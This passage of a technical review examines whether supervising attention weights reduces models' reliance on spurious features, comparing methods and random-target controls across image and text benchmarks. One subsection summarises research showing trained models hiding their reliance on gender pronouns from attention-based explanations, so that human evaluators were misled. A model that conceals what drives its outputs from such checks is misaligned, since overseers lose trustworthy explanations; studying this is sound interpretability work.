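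This is good evidence for the task loss, because the same kind of attention module selected either part of the image depending on the labels. The balanced sample matters so much because nothing else in the method favours the object.

The accuracy gains over last-layer retraining were smaller but appeared on all six benchmarks. The figures below are for test images that break the spurious pattern.

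| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes (digit and object) | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Chew and Wang added the balanced sample to the training data for ordinary training, so extra data doesn't explain the difference. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well involves more parameters than DAR but helped less on Spuco-Animals, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain it either.

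DAR can only use differences in location. On coloured digits, where the spurious colour covers the same pixels as the shape, it did no better than last-layer retraining. Both methods also depend on the frozen layers' features. The Waterbirds figures here are far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached, probably because Chew and Wang used a smaller network without pretraining.

### Changing the attention formula

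A developer who knows nothing about the spurious pattern can still make it harder for any token to dominate attention. Govindarajan and colleagues do this with QUEST, which normalises the keys. They tested it on their toy task and on real images.

On ImageNet, QUEST raised the accuracy of a small image Transformer from 72.6% to 73.4%, averaged over three training runs. Normalising only the queries gave 72.7%, and versions that normalised both queries and keys gave between 71.6% and 72.5%. The gains were mostly smaller in larger models, at 0.5 points for a medium-sized model (82.7% to 83.2%) and 0.2 points for the two largest. The same medium-sized model improved more, from 34.8% to 37.6%, on ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

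QUEST also prevented some training runs from breaking down, so it is useful even if it doesn't reduce reliance on spurious patterns. Its better accuracy on hard photos could come from steadier training or from attention that covers more of the object. Govindarajan and colleagues illustrate the second explanation with a photo of several macaws. After they added noise to the upper part, a standard model misclassified the photo, but the QUEST model still recognised the birds in the lower part. They did not remove or reverse a known spurious feature in ImageNet, so these results don't show that QUEST reduces reliance on one.

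### Removing misleading tokens before distillation

The remaining method, LeaF, applies to language models that solve maths and coding problems. It uses distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose removing from some training prompts the words that mislead the student.

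Guo and colleagues start with problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For each token, they measure how strongly each model's loss responds to a small change in it, and rescale each model's measurements to run from 0 to 1. They subtract the student's figure from the teacher's. A very low result means the student is sensitive to a token that barely affects the teacher. They treat such tokens as misleading if both models answer correctly once the tokens are removed. They remove one continuous stretch at a time, because removing all the tokens at once often left broken sentences and gave worse results.

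The student then trains on both the original prompt $X$ and the shortened prompt $X\setminus A$:

$$L=\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid X)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid X\setminus A)\big)$$

$p_T$ and $p_S$ are the output probabilities of the teacher and the student, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. The paper's subtitle describes the method as attention distillation, but neither term contains attention weights. The search for misleading tokens uses gradients, and the training matches the student's outputs to the teacher's. Guo and colleagues show one map in which the student's attention moves to the important words of a maths problem, but this is weak evidence of a general change.

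They used teachers with about 70 billion parameters and students with 1 to 3 billion. They report average gains over plain distillation of 2.41 percentage points on three maths benchmarks and 2.48 on three coding benchmarks. The fullest version, which also removes misleading tokens from earlier parts of the response, gains slightly less when averaged over the three students (2.3 points in maths and 2.4 in coding). Shortening only the prompt gives a maths gain of about 1.5 points.

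In their most informative comparison, Guo and colleagues removed the same number of tokens from each prompt but chose them at random. This random masking did worse than plain distillation on two of the three maths benchmarks and slightly better on the third. So the choice of tokens matters, and the gain doesn't come from shortening prompts or adding variety. This counts against the idea that all such gains are ordinary regularisation, but only for methods that remove tokens, since LeaF has no attention loss.

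Another of their results is less convincing. Removing the misleading tokens, without any training, raised accuracy by more than 20 points on maths problems. But they measured this on problems the student had already got wrong, so no change to the prompt could have lowered accuracy.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation | Only a strength for the extra term |
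| Input-gradient penalty | Marks on irrelevant inputs |
| MaskTune | A threshold for covering pixels |
| Last-layer retraining and DAR | A balanced sample, usually built with labels for the spurious feature |
| QUEST | Nothing about the task |
| LeaF | A stronger teacher and problems with known answers |

Supporters of attention supervision can reply that the most effective alternatives also use outside knowledge. To build a balanced sample, someone usually has to know which feature is spurious and label it. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the groups to be balanced are often unknown or expensive to label, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods use such labels at least to choose their settings. A human rationale, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to have noticed the spurious pattern. An annotator who marks "superb" leaves out the exclamation mark even without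 suspecting that it is spurious.

This is the best reply, but it is also an argument against supervision, because the same annotator may leave out "moving". With a balanced sample, the model can use any word that still predicts the label, including words that no annotator would mark.

LeaF uses a teacher in place of human annotations, but if the teacher relies on the exclamation mark as the student does, their sensitivities to it will differ little and the method will leave the exclamation mark in place. Entropy regularisation and QUEST use no outside knowledge, so they can't distinguish a dominant genuine feature from a dominant spurious one.

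The two approaches can also be combined. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest using object masks instead of a balanced sample to select the features that the last layer uses. The developer would still have to pay for the masks, but would retrain only that layer.

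## Whether supervising attention changes what the model relies on

An attention loss can reach zero while the model still uses the spurious pattern, because the loss controls how much weight each position gets but not what information earlier layers have put there.

In the three-token example, suppose all the attention weight is on "superb", as the target requires, but an earlier layer has added the exclamation mark's value to the value at that position. In training, the position holds 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is 3 and the prediction is right. When the pattern reverses and the mark's value is −2, the position holds 1 − 2 = −1, so the prediction is wrong even though the mark has no attention weight.

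Training on the task loss encourages this copying. If the earlier layer copies a share $c$ of the mark's value, the output in training is $1+2c$, and the loss falls from 0.313 with no copying to 0.049 with full copying. Moving all the attention weight to "superb" triples the starting gradient on $c$, from −0.18 with equal weights to −0.54, because the position that receives the copy then has all the weight instead of a third. Once $c$ exceeds one half, the model gets the reversed review wrong.

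A model can also keep a small weight on the mark and enlarge the mark's value. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 200 adds as much to the output as a weight of 1 on a value of 2. In a large model, the attention loss also leaves out many heads and layers.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that trained models do find such routes. They picked words that a model needed and penalised attention to them by adding this term to the task loss:

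$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}a_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of penalised words. In one task, models classified Wikipedia biographies as describing a man or a woman, and the labels depended only on the pronouns. The results with $\lambda=1$ were:

| Model | Accuracy when trained without pronouns | Attention on pronouns, no penalty | Attention on pronouns, with penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
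|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over separate word vectors | 66.8% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Recurrent network | 63.3% | 96.8% | Almost 0 | 100% |
| BERT | 72.8% | 80.8% | Almost 0 | 99.9% |

The models could not have reached this accuracy without the pronouns. To find out how the models used them, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero after training. The recurrent network still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, so information from the pronouns had passed to neighbouring positions before the attention step. The simplest model can't pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Its pronoun vectors had grown longer during training, which made up for their low attention weights.

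They also showed three graduate students the attention highlights of recurrent networks that used gender to tell surgeons from other physicians. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalty, they thought it had influenced none, although the network's accuracy still depended on gender.

This shows that the bypass is easy, but in the biography task the pronouns were the only reliable evidence, and Pruthi and colleagues selected models whose accuracy had stayed within 2% of the original. A model with attention supervised towards "superb" has a legitimate alternative to the exclamation mark, so it might switch to relying on that word.

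### Supervised attention and independent attributions

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested supervision towards rationales. They trained BigBird, a relative of RoBERTa that can read long texts, on SST-2's 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, and ran each method with 15 random seeds. The basic method adds an absolute-error loss on the classification token's top-layer attention, averaged over heads.

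They scored agreement with the rationales as the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 50. They computed this score for the attention weights and for attribution methods that the training had not targeted. One of these, DecompX, follows each word's contribution through every component of the model. Another, ALTI, combines attention weights and values across layers but leaves out the feed-forward networks.

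| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX (with classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Added loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Added loss on attention rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Strict limit on the top-layer attention loss | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Strict limit on the rollout loss | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

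Adding a loss on top-layer attention raised that attention's agreement with the rationales by 43 points but did not change DecompX's agreement with them. When Ferreira and colleagues scored each layer separately, only the top layer agreed more with the rationales. They conclude that the models satisfied the attention loss in the top layer but kept using words outside the rationales in lower layers, where the loss did not apply.

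ALTI's rise from 59.0 to 64.5 could reflect a real change in what the model relies on, but its formula includes the supervised attention weights, so it would probably rise somewhat even without one. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a model on the attention loss alone, with no classification task, ALTI rose to 78.2 while DecompX fell to 52.0.

### Guiding the top layer or the whole model

A loss on attention rollout is harder to satisfy by copying, because rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Rollout also treats half of each position's content as carried over unchanged from the layer below. Suppose the top layer puts all its weight on the position of "superb", and in the layer below, that position divides its attention equally between itself and the exclamation mark. The mark then has no weight in the top layer, but in rollout it has a quarter of the weight that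 comes through "superb", so the loss penalises this copying. The loss can still miss a small weight on a very large value vector, since rollout doesn't include the value vectors.

Adding a rollout loss with λ = 1 changed almost nothing, including rollout itself. Ferreira and colleagues then trained on the rollout loss alone to find how low it could go, and minimised the task loss while keeping the rollout loss close to that value. This raised every independent measure, including DecompX by 18 points. Constraining top-layer attention in the same way didn't raise DecompX, so top-layer supervision was ineffective partly because of where it was applied, not only how strongly.

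The models that relied more on the marked words were less accurate. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, and every column after the first shows results on shifted data.

| Training | SST-2 | Movies (long film reviews) | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon (film and TV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Added loss on top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
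| Added loss on attention rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Strict limit on the top-layer attention loss | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Strict limit on the rollout loss | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

### Why accuracy and reliance came apart

Supervising top-layer attention improved the average score on all four shifted datasets without clearly changing what the model relies on. The scores rose partly because fewer runs went badly. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points on Movies and from 1.0 to 0.4 on Yelp. An added loss can make training steadier without teaching the model which words to use. The gains are also small for 15 seeds, and only the gain on Yelp exceeds twice its standard error, based on the reported standard deviations.

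The strict limit on rollout probably hurt because unmarked words, like "moving" in the earlier example, can be genuine evidence too. Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual runs and found no correlation between agreement with the rationales and accuracy on shifted data, even when they measured both on the same shifted dataset.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar mismatch in chest X-rays, using networks without attention. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from one direction, and the test data reversed this. The score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones is 0.5 at chance. The overlap is measured between a gradient heatmap and boxes that doctors had drawn around the signs of disease.

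| Training | Ranking score on reversed data | Overlap with doctors' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the boxes (GradMask) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty when the area outside the boxes changes the internal features (ActDiff) | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff did best on the reversed data, but its heatmaps overlapped the boxes slightly less than the untreated network's did. Viviano and colleagues suggest that spurious features can also lie inside the boxes, and that filters learned from features inside the boxes may respond to similar features outside them. In artificial images where the spurious feature was clearly separate from the marked objects, accuracy and heatmaps improved together.

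### How much the attributions can miss

Defenders of attention supervision can question the methods used to measure what a model relies on. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that explanations from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, did not change even when supervision made models less sensitive to planted punctuation. Unchanged attributions are therefore weak evidence that reliance has not changed.

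The agreement score is also insensitive to how much the model relies on a single token. If the exclamation mark drops from first to last in the ranking, the score rises by only 5 points in a 25-word sentence with five marked words, and by 0.2 points in a 489-token review with 33 marked tokens. SST-2 also has no planted spurious pattern, so Ferreira and colleagues could not check whether supervision had removed one.

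But DecompX can detect changes in reliance, since its score rose by 18 points under the strict limit on rollout. Ferreira and colleagues also tested how well each method identified the words that predictions depended on, by removing the highest-ranked words or keeping only those. DecompX and ALTI did best. The experiment is therefore good evidence that top-layer supervision didn't make these models rely much more on the marked words in general. Both methods could have missed a smaller change, such as a model no longer relying on one punctuation mark.

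How well agreement with human marks predicts accuracy depends on the quality of the attribution method. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) analysed four million predictions by models that answer questions about images. When an attribution did well in removal tests, the prediction was right about 90% of the time if the attribution agreed closely with human marks, and about 12.5% of the time if it agreed least. When the attribution did badly, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, but they explain why attention that looks human can accompany wrong answers.

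### Whether the supervision was too local or too strict

Another objection is that Ferreira and colleagues supervised the wrong part of the model. They averaged all the heads in one layer, whereas Stacey and colleagues chose the heads that benefited most. Ferreira and colleagues suggest learning which layers and heads to supervise. This might work, but in the three-token example, supervising more heads in the top layer wouldn't stop a lower layer from copying the mark's value, so the supervision would have to reach that lower layer.

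The failure of the strict limit on rollout is less conclusive. Ferreira and colleagues required the model to match the rationales almost as closely as it could, which is much more than a developer would need to weaken one spurious pattern. They also tried values of λ between 0 and 100 and found that the task loss rose as the rollout loss fell, but they measured these losses on SST-2, not accuracy on shifted data. A moderate amount of whole-model guidance might still reduce reliance on a spurious pattern without hurting task performance much.

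### Tests that change the input or the computation

Interventions give stronger evidence of reliance than attributions, but only if they cover the routes the model could be using. The table shows three models' outputs on the three-token example. Setting an attention weight to zero there leaves the others unchanged.

| Intervention | All weight on the mark | All weight on "superb", no copying | All weight on "superb", full copying |
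|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Set the mark's attention weight to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Replace the mark with a filler in the input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the mark's value to −2 in the input | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Setting the attention weight to zero does not detect the copying at all. Replacing the mark in the input does, because the output falls from 3 to 1, but the prediction stays correct. Only reversing the mark makes the copying produce a wrong prediction. A developer should therefore reverse the suspected pattern in the input and compare models trained with and without attention supervision on the same data. If supervision has made the model rely on the core token instead, the reversal will change its output much less than the unsupervised model's.

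A developer can find out which route a model uses by changing its internal activations. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with the actors' names they had planted in film reviews. They took a positive review with a random name and inserted activations recorded from the same review with the "negative" actor's name, but only along one route, from the first feed-forward layer through a few late attention heads to the output. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the "negative" name was in the text. So this route carried a little over half of the effect, and other routes carried the rest.

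Switching off the responsible heads in the trained model also weakened the effect of the names, with little damage to its other predictions. Attention can therefore be a useful place to correct a model. But the model cannot adapt when a head is switched off after training, whereas with an attention loss during training, the other layers can learn to carry the same information. Running the activation test before and after supervision would show whether this happens. If the supervised heads carry less of the effect but swapping the names still changes as many predictions, the model has rerouted the information.

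Inserting foreign activations can disturb a model even when they carry nothing it uses. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which tests whether language models use their written reasoning, controls for this with a placebo that replaces activations at an equal number of randomly chosen positions. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which the replacement has to change the answer to the one the altered reasoning step implies, and a drop in confidence doesn't count. This criterion is less useful for classifying reviews as positive or negative, because there is only one wrong answer, so a test of attention supervision on reviews would need the placebo more.

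A developer can also build an intervention into the training. *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (Rašajski et al., 2026) compares the output under the learned attention weights with the output under random weights, and trains the difference to predict the label. This rewards attention weights that improve the prediction, even if they favour the wrong token. In the three-token example, random weights produce an average output of 1. Putting all the weight on the exclamation mark improves on that by 1, while putting it all on "superb" doesn't improve on it, so the extra loss would favour the exclamation mark.

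An intervention also has to change the feature that will differ in later use. Ying and colleagues hid either the image regions that people had marked as unimportant or everything else, and measured how models responded. Across many models, these measures did not help predict accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on same-source data alone correlated with accuracy on shifted data at 0.86, and adding the measures gave 0.85. This is probably because the shift changed which kinds of questions were common, while the interventions changed the images. A model can ignore every irrelevant part of an image and still guess the answer from the first words of the question.

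## Whether it matters where the model is told to attend

An attention loss can raise accuracy without making a model rely more on the marked words, as Ferreira and colleagues found when they supervised the top layer. A random-target control tests whether such a gain comes from telling the model where to attend. The developer trains one model's attention towards human rationales and another's towards the same number of randomly chosen tokens, keeping everything else the same. If both improve equally over a model trained on the task loss alone, the gain doesn't depend on which tokens are targeted. If the random targets help less, the difference is what the rationales' content adds.

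### What a random target does to attention

With KL divergence, the attention loss has a gradient of $\lambda(a_i-t_i)$ on each score. If each of a text's $n$ tokens is equally likely to be a target, this gradient splits into two parts:

$$\lambda(a_i-t_i)=\lambda\left(a_i-\tfrac1n\right)+\lambda\left(\tfrac1n-t_i\right)$$

The first part pulls attention towards equal weights. The second averages to zero over many texts, so it acts as noise. Both effects can improve accuracy, as explained earlier.

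In the three-token example, suppose the noise averages out and λ is 0.2. The exclamation mark then keeps 63% of the attention weight with random targets, compared with 16% when the target is "superb". If the mark's value changes to −2, the output is about −1.0 with random targets and 0.5 with the correct target. Random targets slightly reduce the weight on the spurious token, but only the correct target fixes the prediction.

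Some researchers choose the random targets for this control from all tokens or image regions, and others only from those that people left unmarked. Some draw new targets on every pass through the data, which prevents the model from memorising a fixed target along with its text.

### Wrong image regions that helped as much as right ones

The first strong case came from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about a photo. Models often guess the answer from the wording of the question. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by answering "tennis" without using the photo. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 exposes this by giving each type of question a different distribution of answers in the test set than in the training set.

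By 2019, two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this benchmark by 8 to 10 points. Both used human cues about which image regions mattered, but instead of attention weights they supervised gradients, which measured how sensitive an answer's probability was to each region. HINT trained the ranking of these sensitivities to match a human ranking, while SCR penalised the model when an unimportant region influenced the correct answer more than an important one did.

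Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with deliberately wrong cues. They started from a trained network called UpDn, which detects objects in a photo and computes attention weights over them. They made irrelevant cues by reversing the human importance scores, and random cues by drawing a score between 0 and 1 for each region, either once or anew on every pass through the data. The table shows averages over five runs.

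| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The choice of cues made almost no difference to test accuracy, and none of the differences between versions of the same method was statistically significant. HINT with human cues and HINT with wrong cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions, compared with about 84% for HINT with human cues and the original network.

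Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by weakening the associations the network had learned between questions and their usual answers. On VQAv2, a benchmark where those associations still hold in the test data, HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this explanation, they replaced the cues with a penalty that trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero. For a correct answer with probability $p$, the task loss is $-\log p$ and the penalty is $-\log(1-p)$. Their sum is lowest at $p=1/2$, so the penalty discourages confidence even when the network is right. The penalty uses no information about the images, yet applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as HINT or SCR did.

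Networks trained with the human cues were slightly more likely than the other versions to base a correct answer on a relevant region, but this did not show up in their test accuracy. Even for HINT, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant regions in 70% of correct answers. For SCR, the figure was 80%.

Common practice on this benchmark also made such gains easier to obtain. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticizes the practice of reporting each model at the point in training where it scored highest on the VQA-CP test set. This uses the shifted test data to decide when to stop training, so the score no longer measures how well the model handles an unseen shift.

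### Supervision that random cues don't match

Ying and colleagues replied that the content of the cues can matter if training uses them differently. Their method, VisFIS, adds four losses that train the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it has only the unimportant ones, to give unimportant regions low importance scores, and to match its importance scores to the human ones overall.

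They tested the method with both human and random cues on three datasets. Accuracy on the shifted tests with UpDn was:

| Dataset | No cues | VisFIS, human cues | VisFIS, random cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random cues made the model worse on every dataset, so this gain can't come from regularisation that any cue would provide. But because random cues were harmful, comparing human cues with them exaggerates the benefit of human ones. A fairer comparison is with a version that hides random regions of each image, choosing new ones each time. That version uses no human information and reached 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI, about 4.7 points below the version with human cues.

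Ying and colleagues also randomised the cues for one loss at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell to 36.7% when the "important" regions for answering were random, and to 39.6% when the overall importance scores had random targets. Random cues for the loss on unimportant regions gave 44.2%, slightly better than human cues, so only the other two losses pass the random-target test.

It makes sense that a fixed random selection gives the worst result, because it often hides the object that the question is about. If the model is asked the colour of a cube it can't see, it can only guess from the question or memorise the answer. Correct cues give the model the evidence without the distractions, which changes the task loss itself, whereas an attention loss leaves the whole input available.

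This is good evidence that human cues can help, but weak evidence for attention supervision. Ying and colleagues tried supervising UpDn's attention weights in early experiments, judged it ineffective and did not pursue it. HINT and SCR also did worse than random masking in their shifted tests on CLEVR-XAI.

### Cues that pointed at missing objects

Another reply is that the human cues in these experiments were often wrong by the time they reached the model. UpDn receives a list of detected objects instead of the photo itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that in 70% of their GQA training questions, the detector had missed or misidentified at least one object needed for the answer.

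The usual method also treats a detected object as relevant if it overlaps the marked location, even if the detector misidentified it. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, the model is trained to use the "horse" to answer "cow". This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 matched the annotated objects in both location and content.

Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by adding the missing objects and fixing the wrong descriptions. They did not correct the test data, but they also gave a separate score for the questions where the detector had found everything. The table shows accuracy on those questions in the shifted test set. Attention alignment, which adds a loss on UpDn's attention weights, is the method closest to the attention supervision studied here.

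| Method | Original training data | Corrected training data and cues |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Attention alignment | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

Attention alignment slightly lowered accuracy with the original data, but with corrected data it added 3.6 points to the 6.6 gained from the correction itself. The gain over the whole shifted test set was smaller, at 1.4 points.

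The random-cue experiment was not repeated on the corrected data, but another comparison partly replaces it. On the corrected objects, attention alignment reached 64.0% accuracy when trained with cues based only on location, and 66.2% when the cues also had to match in content. More accurate attention targets therefore helped even though the input was the same.

These results weaken any general conclusion from Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, because human cues that point to the wrong objects might work no better than random ones. But correcting the data required detailed annotations of each image, and Reich and Schultz described objects with word vectors instead of ordinary image features. They found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where people had marked regions rather than named objects, and suggest that its common-sense questions and sparse annotations made the correction harder.

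The shifted tests are also a poor measure of whether a model uses the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz checked whether UpDn's answers depended on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, it answered 36% of questions correctly without relying on those objects and 14% correctly while relying on them. A method can therefore improve grounding without improving accuracy, or the reverse.

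A harder test changed the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, but kept the question the same. UpDn scored 16% on this test after ordinary training and 64% after training on corrected data. Neither kind of training added a loss on the model's attention. This suggests that the task loss can teach a model to use the right objects if the input reliably contains them.

### Random words in text classifiers

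Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the most thorough random-target control on attention weights in language models. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on three tasks:

- judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, with long reviews from IMDb and short extracts from a collection called SST
- detecting hateful or abusive posts
- deciding whether a comment is for or against a given topic

They trained the models on anywhere from 100 examples to the full training set, and tested them on data from the same source and from other sources. They averaged three runs with different random seeds for each setting.

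They trained models with each of the five attention losses described earlier. For the random targets, they selected the same number of tokens as people had marked in each text, avoiding the marked words where possible. This control therefore directed attention to words that annotators had considered unimportant, much like the irrelevant cues in Shrestha and colleagues' experiment. They also tested Attanasio and colleagues' entropy term, which spreads attention evenly.

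The table shows F1 scores for BERT trained on 500 IMDb reviews. Yelp contains reviews of local businesses, so it is shifted data.

| Attention loss | IMDb, human targets | IMDb, random targets | Yelp, human targets | Yelp, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
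| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Without supervision, BERT scored 0.74 on IMDb and 0.53 on Yelp, so both human and random targets improved it a lot. Averaged over the five losses, human targets beat random ones by less than two points on either dataset. The choice of loss mattered more than which words the model was told to attend to, and random targets did better than human ones when the loss was absolute error.

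These gains were largest with little training data. With all 1,472 reviews, BERT scored 0.92 on IMDb without supervision, 0.91 to 0.95 with human targets and 0.88 to 0.94 with random ones. With 500 reviews, the unsupervised score also varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.16), so part of the gain may come from avoiding bad runs.

BERT's published same-source results for hate speech are identical to its results for SST, which looks like a copying error. The film-review figures don't have this problem and are enough to show that much of the benefit doesn't require human rationales.

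### Why random targets can help

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss makes memorisation harder by adding noise. They tested this by shuffling the training labels. The shuffled labels had no relation to the texts, so a model could lower its training loss only by memorising individual examples.

Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The supervised models did not converge, and their loss curves looked much the same with human and random targets. The attention loss therefore hindered memorisation regardless of which words the model was trained to attend to. The supervised models still learned well when trained on the real labels, which suggests that the loss did not just slow all learning.

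The entropy term pushes attention towards equal weights without assigning different targets to different texts, and its results were similar to those of the unsupervised model. So the benefit of random targets probably comes from the noise rather than from more even attention. The strength of each method varied, however, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Attention that moved while SHAP did not

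Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested whether supervision changed what the models relied on, using SHAP, which estimates a word's importance from how the output changes when different combinations of words are hidden. For most datasets, they computed SHAP scores on 100 test examples and measured agreement with the rationales as Ferreira and colleagues did, here on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Training attention towards human rationales had little effect on how well SHAP agreed with those rationales. For BERT trained on 500 SST extracts with squared error, the attention weights' agreement with the rationales rose from 0.42 to 0.82, but SHAP's rose only from 0.60 to 0.63. Across the experiments, changes in attention didn't correlate with changes in SHAP. SHAP agreed better with the rationales when a model was more accurate, regardless of how it had been trained.

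This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' results, but an experiment with a known spurious pattern gives a more direct test.

### A planted pattern that random words don't correct

In ordinary reviews nobody knows which spurious patterns a model uses, so Herrewijnen and colleagues planted one. They took 500 IMDb reviews and altered 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in the altered positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in the altered negative ones.

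They then tested each model on reviews with the same pattern, reviews with the pattern reversed, and unaltered reviews. Unsupervised BERT scored 1.00 when the pattern held but 0.07 when it was reversed, even though just 25% of its training reviews had been altered.

The table shows two of the harder tests for BERT. The first uses reversed punctuation after training with 25% altered reviews, and the second uses unchanged reviews after training with 75% altered reviews.

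| Attention loss | Reversed, human targets | Reversed, random targets | Unchanged, human targets | Unchanged, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Squared error | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Attention mass | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Absolute error | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Order loss | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

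Here it mattered where the model was told to attend. With squared error, human targets raised the reversed score from 0.07 to 0.27, while random targets raised it only to 0.09. The difference was also large on unchanged reviews, where four of the five losses gave better results with human targets. With order loss, human and random targets gave almost the same results on both tests.

The punctuation still determined most of BERT's answers. When 25% of the training reviews had been altered, the squared-error model scored 0.90 on unchanged reviews, but its reversed score was 0.27. Human supervision closed only about a quarter of the gap between the unsupervised reversed score and the score on unchanged reviews.

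With 75% of reviews altered, human supervision helped BERT recognise sentiment but did not stop it from relying on the punctuation. The squared-error model scored 0.83 on unchanged reviews and 0.01 on reversed ones. In the three-token example at λ = 0.1, reversing the mark's value likewise makes the prediction wrong. Replacing the mark with a filler gives an output of 0.53, and the prediction is right.

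DeBERTa was less susceptible to the pattern, and its results depended even more on the loss. With absolute error and 75% altered reviews, its reversed score was 0.05 without supervision, 0.37 with human targets and 0.20 with random ones. With order loss and 25% altered reviews, it was 0.51 without supervision, 0.71 with human targets and 0.74 with random ones, so random targets helped about as much as human rationales in that setting.

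The random targets in this experiment excluded exclamation marks and question marks, so they also discouraged the model from attending to the planted pattern. This probably made it harder for human targets to outperform them, and it means the human targets' advantage came from marking useful words, not just from leaving out the punctuation.

The exclusion itself may have had little effect. In a review of average length, the softmax target for an excluded token is only about 10% below an equal share of attention. In the three-token example, a target that excludes both "superb" and the exclamation mark puts all its weight on the filler. Training with that target at λ = 0.2 still leaves 58% of the attention on the exclamation mark, because the filler doesn't help predict the label.

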